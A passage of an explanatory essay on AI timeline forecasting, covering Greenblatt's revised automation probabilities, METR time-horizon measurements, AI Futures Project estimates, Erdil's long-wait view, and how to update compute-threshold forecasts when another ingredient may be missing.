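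Converting the figures to conditional probabilities shows which part of the forecast changed. The chance of full automation between 2029 and 2033, given none before 2029, rose only from 33% (25 ÷ 75) to 35% (30 ÷ 85). The evidence made automation before 2029 less likely but barely changed this conditional chance for the later period.

Early in 2026 Greenblatt reversed most of the change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) raises the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. Greenblatt also gives 30% for a weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Comparing this 30% with the earlier 15% would overstate the effect of new evidence, because about 4 of the 15 percentage points come from the change in definition.

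Several models had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and AI could now complete some programming projects that would take people months or years, if it could easily test its own work and keep fixing mistakes. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. On ordinary internal tasks at AI companies, they were a half to a third as long as on METR's. Time horizons on the two kinds of work therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which is five or six doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress at the pace of 2025. A forecaster who measures how close AI has come to being transformative has to say which tasks the measurement is based on, and whether those tasks are the ones holding back transformative AI.

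Greenblatt also avoided counting AI's help with research twice. If AI is more useful than expected, it is both closer to full automation and likely to speed up progress this year. But the forecast already assumed that progress would accelerate as AI approached full automation, so adding a separate speed-up would count that acceleration again.

The AI Futures Project has tried to reduce its dependence on a single measure. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate programming, or whether any finite one would. Estimates based on revenue and coding uplift gave similar dates to the estimate based on time horizons, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The three estimates are not independent, because the same improvements in models lengthen time horizons, raise revenue and help programmers. The group averages the methods,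 which avoids counting those improvements three times.

Measurements of current abilities can be poor. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles programmers' speed. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, while responses to a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a starting factor of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029 for an automated programmer, and a factor of 4 gives September 2027.

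The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues has a similar weakness. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and the forecast's figure of 1.7 is close to 2^0.8. Applying the same exponent to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. Keeping only simulations near 1.7 treats a rough estimate as exact. It would be better to keep them all and weight each by how well it fits METR's range.

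Comparing the pace of progress with a detailed scenario also gives more than a yes-or-no answer. Lifland and Kokotajlo first put progress at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, then raised their estimate to about 75% after more data arrived in July 2026. The scenario's final acceleration lasts throughout 2027. If the pace is measured from the scenario's publication in April 2025, that acceleration would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65%, or from August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%.

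### Why Erdil still expects a long wait

Erdil has seen the same progress but still doubts that AI could improve itself very quickly with a fixed supply of chips, and gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. Yet in the November 2026 debate published by Patel, Erdil predicted that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

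These views are consistent if impressive abilities are also likely when the requirement is still far away. In 2023 Erdil expected AI to become very good at some things while keeping strange weaknesses, such as GPT-4's trouble with noughts and crosses, that would stop it from replacing people in most jobs. Someone who thinks this might judge current abilities to be only 1.5 times as likely if the requirement is near as if it is far, while another forecaster would say three times. In the running example, the next order of magnitude then has a 12% probability instead of 19%.

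Erdil's forecast has nevertheless changed a lot. In April 2025, Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AGI to take another three decades, until about 2055. Nineteen months without AGI would have pushed that date slightly later, so other evidence must explain why his new median is about fifteen years earlier, unless he meant something much weaker by "full automation".

In the 2023 dialogue, another participant proposed testing whether an AI trained on some kinds of video game could become decent at a completely different kind after about an hour of play. Erdil agreed that passing this test would probably change the forecast substantially. An AI that beats every game on Steam in 2027 would pass only if its developer had not trained it on similar games. Forecasters are less likely to reinterpret a result afterwards if they write down the test in advance, including the conditions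 under which the result would count.

### When compute was not the only thing missing

A sharp cut is valid only if a run with enough compute would have succeeded. But a run can also fail because its developer lacked the right data, a necessary algorithm or the engineering effort to combine the components. A later run with the same compute could then succeed, even though the cut gave that outcome zero probability.

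Kokotajlo had assumed that at least one laboratory would take the fastest route to AGI, but in the 2023 dialogue came to think that the main obstacle over the next five years might well be laborious engineering and a lack of conviction, more than compute. More recently, Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote software that coordinates existing models and makes them check their work. With it, the models completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work on each of two large programming projects. On a hard AI research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were poor at finding and choosing ideas. Better engineering revealed abilities that the models already had, but it did not fix this weakness.

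Suppose that in the running example transformative AI needs one other ingredient besides enough compute, and that before looking at the runs the forecaster gives a 50% chance that developers already have it. The update then removes only half of the 11.5% probability below the frontier, rather than all of it as a sharp cut would, because the other half belongs to cases where developers had enough compute but lacked the ingredient. After rescaling, the chance that developers already have enough compute is 5.8 ÷ 94.2, or 6.1%.

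Suppose there is also a 20% chance that developers find the missing ingredient in the coming year.

| Effective compute in the coming year | Chance of arrival, sharp cut | Chance of arrival, with a second ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the frontier | 0% | 1.2% |
| Grows tenfold | 8.8% | 6.2% |

If an update gives exactly zero probability of arrival in a year without a new compute record, as in the top row, it has assumed that compute was the only thing missing. The bottom row shows that correcting this does not always bring the forecast date closer. The sharp cut also assumes that having enough compute will be sufficient next year, so it overstates the chance that a larger run will succeed.

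The other ingredient must be something that effective compute leaves out, which might be a new source of training data or a way for models to keep learning after release. If a later run succeeds only because of the steady algorithmic progress already in the multiplier, it has more effective compute and so is not at the same level. Adding a separate chance of finding better algorithms would count that progress twice.

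The other ingredient may also depend on compute. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and Davidson, discusses breakthroughs that pay off only at large scale, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. If the missing ingredient is like this, researchers may be unable to recognise it until they have more compute, and a year without larger runs would be less likely to produce it than the 20% suggests. The paper also considers whether a shortage of data could stop AI from rapidly improving itself. Davidson thinks it would not. A forecaster who disagrees should give a lower chance that developers already have what they need, and so remove less probability for each failure.

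That chance depends partly on the number of attempts. By April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and only two above 10^26. Thirty attempts are less likely than two to have all missed a method that would have worked, although developers who copy one another's methods can all miss the same thing. The forecaster can therefore remove most of the probability at levels that many developers have tried and less close to the frontier. This turns the sharp cut into a slope below the frontier, whereas Cotra's ramp lies above it.
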